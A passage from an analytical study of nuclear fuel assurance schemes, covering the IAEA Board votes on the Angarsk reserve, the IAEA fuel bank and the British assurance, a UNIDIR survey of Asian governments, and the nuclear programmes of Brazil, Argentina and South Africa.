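The suppliers' reply has changed little. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group say that predictable conditions reduce obstacles to trade and make peaceful cooperation possible, according to *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025). The United States told the 2005 review conference that Article IV gives no unconditional right to technology transfers, and that the supplier should judge whether each transfer serves the treaty's aims, though France had suggested in 2004 that the rules might be too strict on non-sensitive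 equipment. Critics have since taken the dispute to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on peaceful uses in 2021, 2022 and 2024, with growing support. China drafted the resolutions, although it belongs to the group.

Supporters of the fuel schemes replied that nobody had to take part. A government that distrusted the suppliers could ignore the bank and go on buying fuel or build a plant. This is a good reply to the charge that the bank itself would create a cartel, but it does not address the complaint about export rules, which affect buyers whether or not they agree to them.

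### Proposals, money and votes

Gumbi said that non-supplier states had been "merely reactive", since suppliers had made most of the proposals. Yudin agreed, and said it was a serious weakness that the suppliers had designed the schemes without consulting their intended customers. Some states that sold no enrichment did support the idea. According to the United Nations, Estonia, Portugal and Liechtenstein spoke in favour of a fuel bank under the IAEA at the 2010 review conference. None of them had a power reactor, so they were unlikely customers.

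Donors had pledged all the money the bank needed by March 2009, three months before the Board discussed a concrete plan. In June the G-77, chaired by Argentina, called it "premature" to let the Agency accept the pledges. It also recommended that the General Conference, where every member has a vote, take any decision on the fuel schemes by consensus.

That November the G-77, still chaired by Argentina, set out the order in which it wanted decisions made. Members would first agree on common principles, which would apply automatically to every proposal. They would consider particular schemes only after that, and would decide on them by consensus in the General Conference. The Board approved the Russian reserve at the same meeting, with eight votes against.

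The group had a reasonable case for involving all of the IAEA's roughly 150 members, since a scheme that might shape expectations about enrichment concerned them all. Yudin thought that approving schemes by majority vote marginalised developing countries on the Board, and that pushing schemes through without proper consultation could confirm suspicions of coercion. But developing countries in the G-77 held sixteen of the 35 Board seats in November 2009, and they did not vote as a bloc.

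Consensus would have given each of the 150 governments a veto, including any that wanted no scheme at all. It also tends to weaken proposals. At the 2010 review conference, a draft text encouraged "all efforts to further develop" the fuel proposals in conformity with the treaty, but some states resisted, and the final document committed the parties only to further discussion. The supplier states could not easily call consensus unworkable, since they used it in their own group, where it protected them from rules they disliked. Still, a few dozen exporters with similar interests can agree far more easily than the IAEA's whole membership.

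By December 2010 the G-77, then chaired by South Africa, had softened its demand. In its *Statement of the G77 and China during the IAEA Board of Governors* (2010), it asked that the Board consider proposals only after "extensive efforts" to reach consensus. It wanted the IAEA to consult all members closely about money from non-governmental sources, in practice the Nuclear Threat Initiative's $50 million. It also said that states contributing money should have no influence on the decision. Taken literally, that would have disqualified eleven of the Board's 35 members, which had pledged money directly or through the European Union. The bank would still have been approved, since nobody voted against it.

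The G-77, then chaired by Iran, repeated part of this text in March 2011, when the Board considered the British Nuclear Fuel Assurance. It said that a decision affecting all members "should not merely be a donor-driven decision". This complaint applied much more to the fuel bank than to the British scheme, which needed no donors.

Donors did have a good deal of influence over the bank. A private American foundation put the subject on an intergovernmental body's agenda, and kept it there for four years, by offering money with a deadline. That helps explain why members spent those years discussing a store of enriched uranium rather than the natural uranium or finished fuel that the G-77 had asked about. But the foundation left the terms to the IAEA and its members.

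Yudin complained that the opponents often failed to present an alternative, and did not make clear whether they opposed all multilateral schemes or only particular designs, or how they would limit the risks of enrichment. This was partly fair. Argentina had offered an answer in 2005: enforce the existing rules. The G-77 repeatedly asked for an open-ended working group and a common framework, but in its statements to the Board it never said what the framework should contain. A draft framework would have been harder to dismiss as delay, though it might also have exposed disagreements inside the group.

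### International control of every enrichment plant

Putting every enrichment plant in the world under multilateral control, including those in Russia, France and the United States, would have met the main objection on each side. No government could have used a national plant to make bomb material, and no small group of states could have kept the technology for itself. Mohamed ElBaradei had made this the last stage of his plan. He told governments that any mechanism that "smacks of inequality or dependency" would never get started.

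Proposals for international control date back to 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put the dangerous parts of nuclear energy under an international authority. It failed because national aims conflicted. Austria, which has no nuclear power plants, offered a modern version. States would first report their fuel-cycle activities and transfers to the IAEA. Later, the Agency would act as a compulsory broker in every fuel transaction, and all fuel-cycle plants would come under multilateral control. Austria's delegate told the 2008 meeting that only a system treating all states equally could end the "confidence crisis".

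Yudin described how a single plant might work. Several states would own it, none with a majority of the shares. All of them would help run it and share the profits, while an established company supplied sealed centrifuges that the other partners could not inspect. The seal would guard against leaks like the one in the 1970s, when A.Q. Khan got his centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor in the Urenco project.

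No state with the technology seemed willing to discuss converting its own plants. Enrichment was a commercial business, so somebody would have had to buy out the shareholders, and nobody had said who would pay or how much. The companies were also likely to resist. Nuclear-armed states would also have lost the option of enriching uranium for weapons in national plants. The United States was unenthusiastic even about new international plants. In January 2010 Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, praised the fuel banks but expressed scepticism about internationally controlled enrichment centres.

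Suppliers who called national enrichment dangerous damaged their case by asking others to accept a restriction they would not consider for themselves. Yudin thought that the suppliers' national plants made it harder to persuade other countries to go without their own, and that most states would accept a far-reaching system only if it made the same demands of everyone.

The leading critics may not have wanted universal control either. Gumbi called for a new multinational framework covering the whole fuel cycle, but the G-77 kept insisting on each state's right to national enrichment, which universal control would end. Brazil would have had to put its own enrichment plant under the same regime as Urenco's. The suppliers never offered universal control, so Brazil and the other critics never had to say whether they would accept it.

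## The votes of 2009 to 2011 and a survey of governments

Governments did have to take a position on three narrower proposals, which the Board of Governors voted on between November 2009 and March 2011. The Board, which had decided by consensus for most of its history, does not publish its tallies, so the counts below come from diplomats who spoke to reporters. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* cites a diplomat in Vienna for the first count. AFP reported the other two in *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank* (2010) and *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011), and Yudin gives the same figures.

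| Scheme | Date | For | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angarsk reserve | 27 November 2009 | 23 | 8: Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Venezuela | 3: India, Kenya, Turkey | Azerbaijan |
| IAEA bank | 3 December 2010 | 28 | 0 | 6: Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia, Venezuela | Pakistan |
| British assurance | 10 March 2011 | 26 | 0 | 8: Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Tunisia, Venezuela | Pakistan |

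None of these votes was close. Abstentions do not count towards a simple majority, so the Russian reserve needed 16 of the 31 votes cast and got 23. The opposition was bitter, as Hibbs (2010) said in *IAEA Meets on Iran, Syria, and Nuclear Fuel Bank*, though he was wrong to call the result narrow. The eight opponents included several of the developing world's most influential governments, and the Board, which usually decided by consensus, had overruled them.

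### From eight votes against to none

No state that voted against the Russian reserve in 2009 voted for the IAEA's fuel bank in 2010. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained. Pakistan's delegation stayed out of the room, which AFP described as a gesture to dissociate the country from the project. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board by then.

Eleven of the 35 seats changed hands between the two votes. Seven of the departing members had voted for the Russian reserve and three against, with Turkey abstaining. Nine of their replacements voted for the IAEA's bank, while Ecuador and Tunisia abstained. Rotation therefore accounted for two of the five extra votes in favour. A third came from Azerbaijan, which had missed the 2009 vote but said afterwards that it would have voted yes. The other two came from India and Kenya, the only governments that moved from withholding support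 to giving it.

Rotation of the Board's membership did more to remove the votes against. A European diplomat told Horner, in *Countries Aim for Fuel Bank Endorsement*, that the new Board had "more friendly" non-aligned members, citing Jordan's replacement of Egypt. Egypt's foreign minister had attacked the idea of a fuel bank in May 2010, so the IAEA's bank would probably have drawn at least one vote against if Egypt had kept its seat. Chance also affected who sat on the Board. In September 2009, the General Conference chose Cameroon over Libya for an African seat by 53 votes to 46, according to the US State Department (2009). Cameroon went on to support all three schemes. Libya might not have, though one vote would not have changed any result.

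Changes in the Board's membership cannot explain why the five opponents that stayed on it stopped voting no. Differences in wording also explain little of the shift. The 2010 plan protected national fuel production at more length, but the 2009 resolution had already promised that treaty rights "will in no way be affected".

The sponsors' handling of the vote changed more. American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published show that Washington had tried to win over the critics in 2009 as well. In August the US State Department's *Nuclear Fuel Banks* (2009) instructed embassies in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia and South Africa to begin a "listening campaign". Diplomats were to ask which practical problems worried each government most and how it would solve them. In November a second State Department cable asked embassies to seek the votes of 32 Board members, all but the United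 States, Russia and Cuba. Diplomats were to ask governments that could not support the reserve to abstain.

All five targets of the listening campaign voted against. On the day of the vote, the American embassy in Brasília was still reporting to the US State Department that Brazil thought a decision premature but would most likely abstain. The request to abstain may have worked on other countries, but Turkey already had its own reason to hold back. On 17 November, according to the US State Department's *Turkey Wants More Information on Angarsk Reserve Proposal*, a foreign ministry official in Ankara had no particular objection but wanted to hear Russia's briefing in Vienna on 19 November, eight days before the Board voted.

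Corey Hinderstein's account supports the complaint about haste. Some of the votes against Angarsk, Hinderstein told Horner, "were not about the resolution, but about the process". Opponents felt that the sponsors had put the issue on the table and told states to say yes or no. South Africa was sensitive about process. Four days before the vote, one of its officials said that it did not, as a rule, co-sponsor a resolution it had not helped to draft, according to the US State Department's *South Africa* (2009).

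The sponsors did better the following year. On 20 September 2010, Steven Chu, the American energy secretary, announced that the United States wanted the IAEA's bank approved at the December meeting, which gave governments more than ten weeks' notice. According to a European diplomat who spoke to Horner, American officials lobbied hard this time and had learned from the vote on Angarsk. Before the meeting, Horner's European source had doubted that longer consultations would change any country's position.

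The sponsors saw no point in delaying a vote, since many non-aligned states looked likely to oppose the bank indefinitely. An American official told Horner that "the impossibility of consensus" had driven the decision. Hibbs added that the sponsors feared losing the Nuclear Threat Initiative's money, and that support on the Board might shrink if relations between rich and developing countries worsened. Director General Amano was also cooler towards the bank than ElBaradei had been.

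On the day of the vote the G-77 repeated its concerns from four earlier Board meetings and added new ones. It wanted a study of who would pay if donations ran short, and a discussion of who would be liable if a shipment arrived late or not at all. It also thought members should have seen all the model agreements before approving the bank. But its tone had changed since November 2009, when it said that no decision was possible at that stage. In December 2010 it listed matters on which it "would have preferred" a full discussion, as if the decision were already made.

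Abstention fits that tone. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela had less reason to complain of being caught by surprise, and they knew they would lose. Voting against would have recorded the same objection but done them more diplomatic harm, particularly when two Gulf states were helping to pay for the bank. This seems a better explanation than a change of mind, because all four abstained again in March 2011.

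### India's vote

India is the clearest case of a government that changed its position, and it publicly explained why. In August 2009 American officials wrote of India's "unique and fundamental concerns" about fuel banks and planned to approach New Delhi separately. India abstained on the Russian reserve but then voted for the IAEA's bank, even though the bank's rules bar India from drawing fuel.

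Deccan Herald published much of the explanation that Dinkar Khullar, India's envoy in Vienna, gave the Board. He said India had experience with the whole fuel cycle and "would like to participate as a supplier state". It saw promise in fuel made with thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into a form of uranium. India also opposed "artificial restrictions" on states able to supply the banks.

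Khullar's other points were ones an opponent might have made. He said that fuel banks should be open to every IAEA member that needed them, and that any member had the right to research the fuel cycle for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so was not bound by the decisions of its review conferences. When an Indian newspaper reported that the vote committed India to accepting inspections at all its reactors, the foreign ministry denied it the next day.

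India's wish to become a supplier does not fully explain its change of vote, because the wish was older than the abstention. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2008) said in September 2008 that India was interested in taking part in fuel banks as a supplier. An American official told Horner that the vote showed "a new level of bilateral cooperation" and that India might once have automatically rejected a text requiring full safeguards. Better relations with Washington probably account for the timing, and the supplier role gave India a way to present the vote at home as a matter of national status. Kenya, the other government that moved from abstention to support, left no comparable explanation.

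### Non-aligned states that supported the schemes

The Non-Aligned Movement formally associated itself with the G-77's statements on the IAEA's bank and the British assurance, but many of its members voted for both proposals. Thirteen members of the movement sat on the Board in November 2009, according to the US State Department (2009), and membership lists show 15 for the following year.

| Vote | Non-aligned members on the Board | For | Against | Abstained | Absent |
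|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angarsk reserve | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| IAEA bank | 15 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| British assurance | 15 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The ten members of the movement that supported the IAEA's bank were Cameroon, Chile, India, Jordan, Kenya, Mongolia, Niger, Peru, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Two-thirds of the movement's members on the Board approved a plan that the movement criticised the same day. These counts leave out Argentina and Brazil, which did not belong to the movement.

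Two non-aligned states, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, also helped to pay for the bank. The Emirates, which joined the Board in 2010, co-sponsored the resolution. It had already promised not to enrich uranium, so it had good reason to want a guarantee for states that buy their fuel. Hibbs had expected support from new Board members that planned to build reactors, and the Emirates and Jordan were both such members. He also reported a fear that fuel banks would stop countries with uranium deposits from earning more by enriching their uranium. Niger, a major uranium producer, still voted for the bank.

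Opposition to the Russian reserve extended beyond the governments friendliest to Iran. At the November 2009 meeting the Board also adopted a resolution urging Iran to comply with its obligations, by 25 votes to 3. Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa abstained on that resolution but voted against the reserve. They opposed an optional stock of fuel more firmly than a rebuke to another developing country, which suggests that they saw the reserve as a matter of their own rights.

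A vote for a fuel bank did not show that a government would give up enrichment. The resolutions contained no such request, and India went on enriching uranium. South Korea co-sponsored the IAEA's bank while it was debating whether to reprocess its used fuel. An abstention was equally poor evidence of a plan to enrich, since Ecuador and Tunisia abstained and neither had a power reactor. A government could also vote yes without being confident in the scheme. According to the US State Department (2009), a German official asked before the Angarsk vote whether Russia could be trusted with nuclear fuel, alluding to the times it had cut off gas to Ukraine. Germany and Ukraine both voted in favour.

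### Peru and Singapore in 2011

The same 35 states sat on the Board in December 2010 and March 2011, so rotation did not affect the third result. Peru and Singapore voted for the IAEA's bank in December but abstained on the British assurance in March. Peru had also supported the Russian reserve, so a general dislike of fuel assurances is unlikely to explain its abstention.

Reports of the closed meeting do not explain either change. The British scheme differed from the banks in ways that the G-77 had criticised, such as the supplier's power to revoke the export licence. Britain's ambassador, Simon Smith, told the Board that the scheme was "entirely voluntary" and one item on a "menu of options", AFP reported. These assurances may have been enough to prevent votes against the scheme, though some states that had backed the bank still did not support it.

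Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador, called the result a diplomatic failure for Britain, which had lobbied for unanimity with American help, according to Trend's *Iran's Envoy to IAEA* (2011). Iran had no vote and an obvious interest in describing it that way. The sponsors had lost two supporters in three months, which was a setback but hardly a failure, since 26 states voted in favour and none against.

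### The UNIDIR survey

Yudin's study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), published in 2011, used a questionnaire to try to learn which arrangements governments might prefer, because a vote on a finished text shows only their position on that text. The questionnaire went to 14 states in East and South-East Asia and to Taiwan. Its first part had 13 general questions, and its second asked governments to rate 18 possible arrangements.

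Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia, Myanmar, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand completed the survey, as did Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council. China sent a statement of its official position instead. Cambodia and Laos said they had no suitable office to answer the questions, and Singapore found them too complex and politically sensitive. Malaysia, North Korea and Vietnam did not reply. Yudin writes that ten states did not respond, but he lists only seven.

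Yudin thought the answers broadly representative of the region, though he acknowledged that replies from every government might have shifted the averages slightly. The voting record suggests a larger bias. Japan, Mongolia and South Korea had supported all three schemes on the Board, and the other respondents had no seat. Malaysia, which voted against Angarsk, and Singapore, which abstained on the British scheme, were the only governments in the region that had withheld support, and neither completed the questionnaire. Indonesia was the only prominent critic to complete it. Yudin also warned that the answers indicated general opinion, not official positions.

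Asked why states without nuclear weapons develop enrichment or reprocessing, all eight respondents chose energy security. Five also chose economic development, but only two chose national prestige or a hedge against future threats. This supports the sponsors' belief that a supply guarantee addressed a real motive. But the respondents did not share the sponsors' main worry, the spread of enrichment. None mentioned it when asked to name the biggest proliferation risks, while four mentioned terrorists and three mentioned existing weapons and slow disarmament.

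In the second part, respondents scored each arrangement from 1 to 5 on its feasibility, its effectiveness in preventing proliferation, its economic and nuclear benefit, and the support it could expect. The table gives the averages.

| Proposal | Feasibility | Effectiveness | Benefit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nationally owned fuel bank run under the IAEA, open to all IAEA members | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
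| 2. IAEA-owned bank, open to all IAEA members | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3. As 1, but only for states meeting their treaty obligations | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 4. As 2, but only for states meeting their treaty obligations | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 5. Supplier guarantees for states that forswear enrichment and reprocessing | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 6. Supplier guarantees for states that do not forswear them | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
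| 7. Enrichment plant run by the IAEA on extraterritorial land | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 8. Reprocessing plant on the same terms | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 9. Regional enrichment plant with sealed technology | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 10. Regional enrichment plant with shared technology | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 11. Regional reprocessing plant | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 12. Suppliers lease fuel and take it back after use | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
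| 13. Global interim storage of used fuel | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 14. Global permanent repository | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 15. Regional interim storage | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 16. Regional permanent repository | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 17. All new enrichment and reprocessing under multilateral control | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 18. All existing plants converted to multilateral control | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

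The survey had only eight respondents, so one government changing its score by two points would move an average by 0.25, and small gaps mean little. Taking back used fuel ranked first on every measure, but none of the three schemes the Board approved offered it. Among the fuel banks, respondents preferred those limited to states that kept their treaty obligations. It made almost no difference to them whether the IAEA or a national government owned the uranium. This suggests that Russian ownership does not explain the difference between the votes on Angarsk and the IAEA's bank, at least for governments like these.

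The most surprising result is that respondents gave more support to guarantees from existing suppliers for states that renounce enrichment (3.4) than for states that do not (2.6). Yudin concluded that not every non-supplier state would oppose an arrangement that required it to give up enrichment. That is plausible, since a country with no plans to enrich loses little by promising not to, and gains if its neighbours promise the same.

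The questionnaire's wording weakens this conclusion. Yudin meant the second guarantee to be open to states whether or not they renounced enrichment, but it could be read as a reward only for states that refused to renounce it. A respondent who read it that way would naturally have scored it lower. The questionnaire also had no question about whether the respondent's own government would sign a renunciation. Indonesia, a vocal critic of the fuel schemes, gave the two guarantees the same scores.

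Governments' willingness to accept limits also depended on who would bear them. Converting every existing plant to multilateral control scored 4.1 for effectiveness and 4.0 for benefit, although ratings of its feasibility ranged from 1 to 5. Japan was the only respondent with enrichment and reprocessing plants to convert, and it rated the idea negatively on all four measures.

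## What Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and South Africa had at stake

Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and South Africa voted against the Russian reserve in November 2009, but they had different nuclear programmes to defend. Brazil had recently started enriching uranium for its reactors. Argentina had a closed enrichment plant, and South Africa had dismantled its plants. Egypt had neither an enrichment plant nor a power reactor.

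| In 2009 | Brazil | Argentina | South Africa | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Small plant at Resende | Plant at Pilcaniyeu, closed | None | None |
| Working power reactors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Additional Protocol | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Member | Member | Member | Not a member |
| Past weapons work | Secret military programme, no bomb | Uninspected plants, no decision to build a bomb | Built bombs, then dismantled them | Early interest, later dropped |

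Explanations of their opposition usually cite commercial interest, energy security, prestige, a wish to keep the option of building a bomb, or principle. Egypt is the most useful case for choosing among these explanations because it had no plant to protect.

### Brazil

Brazil's centrifuges came from its navy, which began developing them in secret in 1979 to fuel a submarine reactor. Earlier attempts to rely on foreign suppliers had gone badly. In 1974 the United States, short of enrichment capacity, withdrew its firm promise of fuel for Brazil's planned reactors. The next year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Washington pressed both governments to drop that technology from the deal, and the German enrichment method never worked on a commercial scale. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global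 Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, traced Brazil's and Argentina's present worries about access to technology partly to American pressure on suppliers in those decades.

President José Sarney announced in 1987 that Brazil could enrich uranium. In May 2006 the state company INB opened a plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, despite international pressure, according to World Politics Review's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Efforts Should Not Neglect South America*. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges from IAEA inspectors behind panels, saying it had to protect its design. Brazil and the IAEA compromised by letting inspectors check the plant without seeing the whole machines.

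By late 2022, the Resende enrichment plant could supply about 70% of the yearly enrichment needs of Angra 1, the smaller of Brazil's two reactors. That is around 47,000 SWU, less than a quarter of what the two reactors use together. At 2010 prices, Brazil could have bought that much enrichment for about $7 million a year.

The case for enrichment looks better if Brazil plans to export the fuel. Brazil has about 5% of the world's known uranium, enough to supply its two reactors for more than 700 years. In 2010 a kilogram of reactor-grade uranium was worth about $2,000, and enrichment accounted for some $800 of that, so a country that sells only natural uranium gives up a large part of the value. In 2016 INB exported enriched uranium for the first time, sending a few tonnes to Argentina for a small reactor.

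Brazil's planned nuclear submarine gave it a reason to enrich uranium that no fuel bank could remove. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban naval reactors, but exporters normally forbid military use of their uranium, and the IAEA's bank supplies only power reactors. A country without nuclear weapons that wants a nuclear submarine therefore has to make the fuel itself or find an ally willing to supply it for that use. The Brazilian navy was still building a land-based prototype reactor in the mid-2020s and did not expect to have the submarine until the 2030s. Brazil opened talks with the IAEA in 2022 on how to safeguard the submarine's fuel.

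Antonio Guerreiro, Brazil's ambassador, complained to the General Conference in September 2009 that the purpose of the various fuel proposals was unclear, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2010). He did not mention the submarine. He said nobody should view the exercise of an inalienable right with suspicion if the state was complying with its safeguards obligations, which was close to the conditional reading of Article IV.

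Guerreiro also saw merit in eventually placing all enrichment and reprocessing under some kind of multilateral control, as ElBaradei wanted, but he suggested working out the details in a future convention banning nuclear weapons. He wanted stricter inspections to wait too, saying it was unfair to ask more of countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons before there was at least a time frame for disarmament.

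Brazil gave up nothing by making this offer, since no nuclear-armed state was about to sign such a convention. Many governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, with support from most of South America, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it and it contains no plan for multilateral enrichment. Still, Guerreiro's position was consistent, because Brazil was willing to discuss limits on every country and rejected only those that singled out countries like itself.

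### Argentina

Argentina had better grounds than most countries for distrusting suppliers. In 1978 a new American law barred most nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. Argentina was then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which one of its ambassadors, José María Ruda, had called the "disarmament of the disarmed". Argentina refused the inspections and lost its American supply of enriched uranium for research reactors, including one it was building for Peru. It secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The military government announced the plant in November 1983, weeks before handing power to elected civilians.

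The Americans had a reasonable case, since they were asking for inspections that Argentina accepted thirteen years later, in 1991. To the Argentines, however, it looked as if the United States had changed the conditions of supply after they had come to depend on it. Fuel assurances are meant to guard against a similar problem, but neither the Russian reserve nor the IAEA's fuel bank would have helped Argentina much. Research reactors commonly use uranium enriched to just under 20%, while the Russian reserve stops at 4.95% and the IAEA's bank serves only power reactors. Argentina's two working power reactors used heavy water and needed fuel with little or no enrichment.

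Research reactors were the more valuable business for Argentina. Merke, in *Argentina in a Changing Nuclear Order*, lists Algeria, Australia, Brazil, Egypt and Peru among the buyers of its reactors, laboratories and radioactive materials for medicine and industry. Argentina could make such customers a better offer if it could also arrange their fuel. Merke found that Argentina opposed putting the fuel cycle under international control because this would deepen the technological divide that already existed under the treaty.

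Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant was poorly suited to commercial enrichment. It used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and needs far more electricity than centrifuges. Argentina reactivated the plant in 2010, and President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced in 2015 that the country was enriching uranium again, though only in small quantities. Argentine scientists were also working on laser enrichment, which had reached the proof-of-concept stage by 2016. Restarting the outdated plant made little commercial sense, but it kept specialists employed and supported Argentina's claim to be a country that enriches uranium.

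Argentina planned a large nuclear expansion in those years. By 2015 it had agreements with China and Russia for three more large reactors, and it was developing a small one, CAREM, that would run on uranium enriched to 3.4%. Little of this has happened. Work on CAREM stopped in 2024 after President Javier Milei's government cut spending, and the government turned to newer designs for small reactors. The Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant is still far from commercial scale.

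Argentina objected to the fuel banks but accepted non-proliferation rules in general. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1994 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, took part in American-led efforts to intercept illegal shipments, and chaired the suppliers' group from June 2015. Merke called Argentina a "loyal opposition". Joining gave it easier access to foreign technology and a say in the rules, which it used to resist the group's conditions for selling enrichment technology.

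### The joint inspection agency and the export rule

Argentina and Brazil had been rivals, and in the 1970s other governments feared a nuclear arms race between them. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both had military governments. Argentina told Brazil of its success with enrichment in a formal note in 1983, and Brazil did the same in 1987. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that both complied.

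Brazil and Argentina report their nuclear material to ABACC under a common accounting system, and inspectors from each country check the other's sites. Januário, in *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics*, calls this a "neighbour-inspects-neighbour" formula and presents it as a fair alternative to a treaty that divides states into haves and have-nots. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which works much like an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement. It took effect in 1994, so both countries had accepted full inspection before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

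ABACC gives Brazil and Argentina good reason to trust each other, because engineers from a former rival know what to look for and have a motive to look hard. But its inspectors check declared material, whereas an Additional Protocol also lets the IAEA look in places where a state has declared none. Without that protocol, the IAEA concludes only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use, not that the state has no undeclared material.

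Brazil gave many reasons for refusing the Additional Protocol. Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, lists the slow pace of disarmament, the ban on nuclear weapons in Brazil's constitution, and a minister's claim that the protocol was a tool of industrial espionage. Hibbs adds a reason the government was less likely to give, which is that Brazil would have to disclose its stocks of highly radioactive waste and so reveal nuclear work it had never declared. Argentina offered little explanation, but according to Merke, it thought the protocol would make an unequal system more unequal.

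Their refusal became a problem for the Nuclear Suppliers Group once the United States gave up trying to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to newcomers. In 2008 Washington accepted a list of conditions for buyers instead, and one proposed condition was having an Additional Protocol. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected, and because the group decides by consensus, its November 2008 draft let a buyer substitute a regional arrangement that "operates to achieve the same objective". Only ABACC and Euratom, the European inspection system, fitted that description, and Euratom's members already had the protocol, so in effect the exception was for Argentina and Brazil.

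Hibbs thought the exception illogical, because the protocol is a set of inspection rights and ABACC is an institution without those rights. The exception also left South Africa alone in its objection. South Africa had concluded an Additional Protocol in 2002 and so already met the condition, which made its objection puzzling to critics. Pretorius (2013), in *Nuclear Politics of Denial*, asked Abdul Minty, South Africa's chief representative in the group, about this. Minty answered that South Africa objected to the exception, not the protocol. South Africa considered it hypocritical to demand the protocol of everyone else while exempting two of the group's own members.

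South Africa had changed its argument, since it had opposed the condition before the exception existed. Pretorius links the earlier position to the fact that South Africa and Belarus were the group's only non-aligned members. South Africa felt obliged to represent countries outside the group, and Egypt was the obvious example of a state in good standing that the rule would exclude.

Turkey blocked the draft as well, in June 2010. The year before, it had complained about a condition that let suppliers refuse a sale because of the "stability and security" of the buyer's region. Turkey borders the Middle East and feared that suppliers would use the condition against it. Some members offered to drop the condition, but by then Turkey objected to any restrictions beyond those in the treaty.

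The group finally agreed at Noordwijk in June 2011. Under the new rule, suppliers should sell enrichment or reprocessing technology only to a country that has an Additional Protocol "or, pending this", is applying suitable safeguards agreements, including a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. Brazil's foreign ministry announced that the group now recognised ABACC as an alternative to the protocol, but Piet de Klerk, who chaired the group, said that the protocol was the norm. *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, who had chaired the group's consultative body, interprets "pending this" as a hope that both countries would eventually sign. That interpretation fits the text better than Brazil's, but the text sets no deadline, so Brazil and Argentina could accept the rule.

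In theory, the new wording lets other countries set up similar arrangements, and Pretorius suggests that South Africa and Egypt could do so. Jonas and his co-authors doubted that suppliers would trust a new arrangement without ABACC's long record. Even Argentina and Brazil gained little in practice, because few holders of centrifuge technology would be likely to sell it to a country that refuses the protocol. They did win official acceptance of their own inspection system, and they showed that, once their own position was safe, they would accept a rule that still excluded Egypt.

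### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It ended the weapons programme in 1989 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It shut its enrichment plants in the 1990s and later dismantled them. The American Nuclear Society's *South Africa tries again to expand its nuclear program* cites an estimate from about 1991 that the country still held some 700 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 80 and 90%. By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for more than twenty bombs. South Africa has since used some of it to make medical isotopes.

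When the South African government began to plan new reactors in the 2000s, it also wanted to enrich uranium again. Under its nuclear policy, reproduced by Acts Online, the state nuclear company, Necsa, was to investigate building a national enrichment capability and, to ensure security of supply, seek access to established foreign programmes. This was a sensible precaution and easy to reconcile with a fuel bank.

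Income from minerals was harder to reconcile with the American proposals. South Africa mines uranium, and the government wanted to process its minerals at home, a policy known as beneficiation. In September 2007 Buyelwa Sonjica, the minister of minerals and energy, declined to join the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. Mail & Guardian's *SA snubs Global Nuclear Energy Partnership* (2007) quotes her as saying that exporting uranium only to get it back refined would be "in conflict with our national policy". Will Tobey, an American official, replied that nobody was asking a state to give up its rights, but added that "it wouldn't make sense to do both", meaning to join the partnership and develop enrichment. This confirmed Sonjica's suspicion that membership would conflict with processing uranium at home. Two days earlier the partnership had opened for signature without the condition that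 members renounce those rights, yet its sponsors plainly still expected members to buy their fuel.

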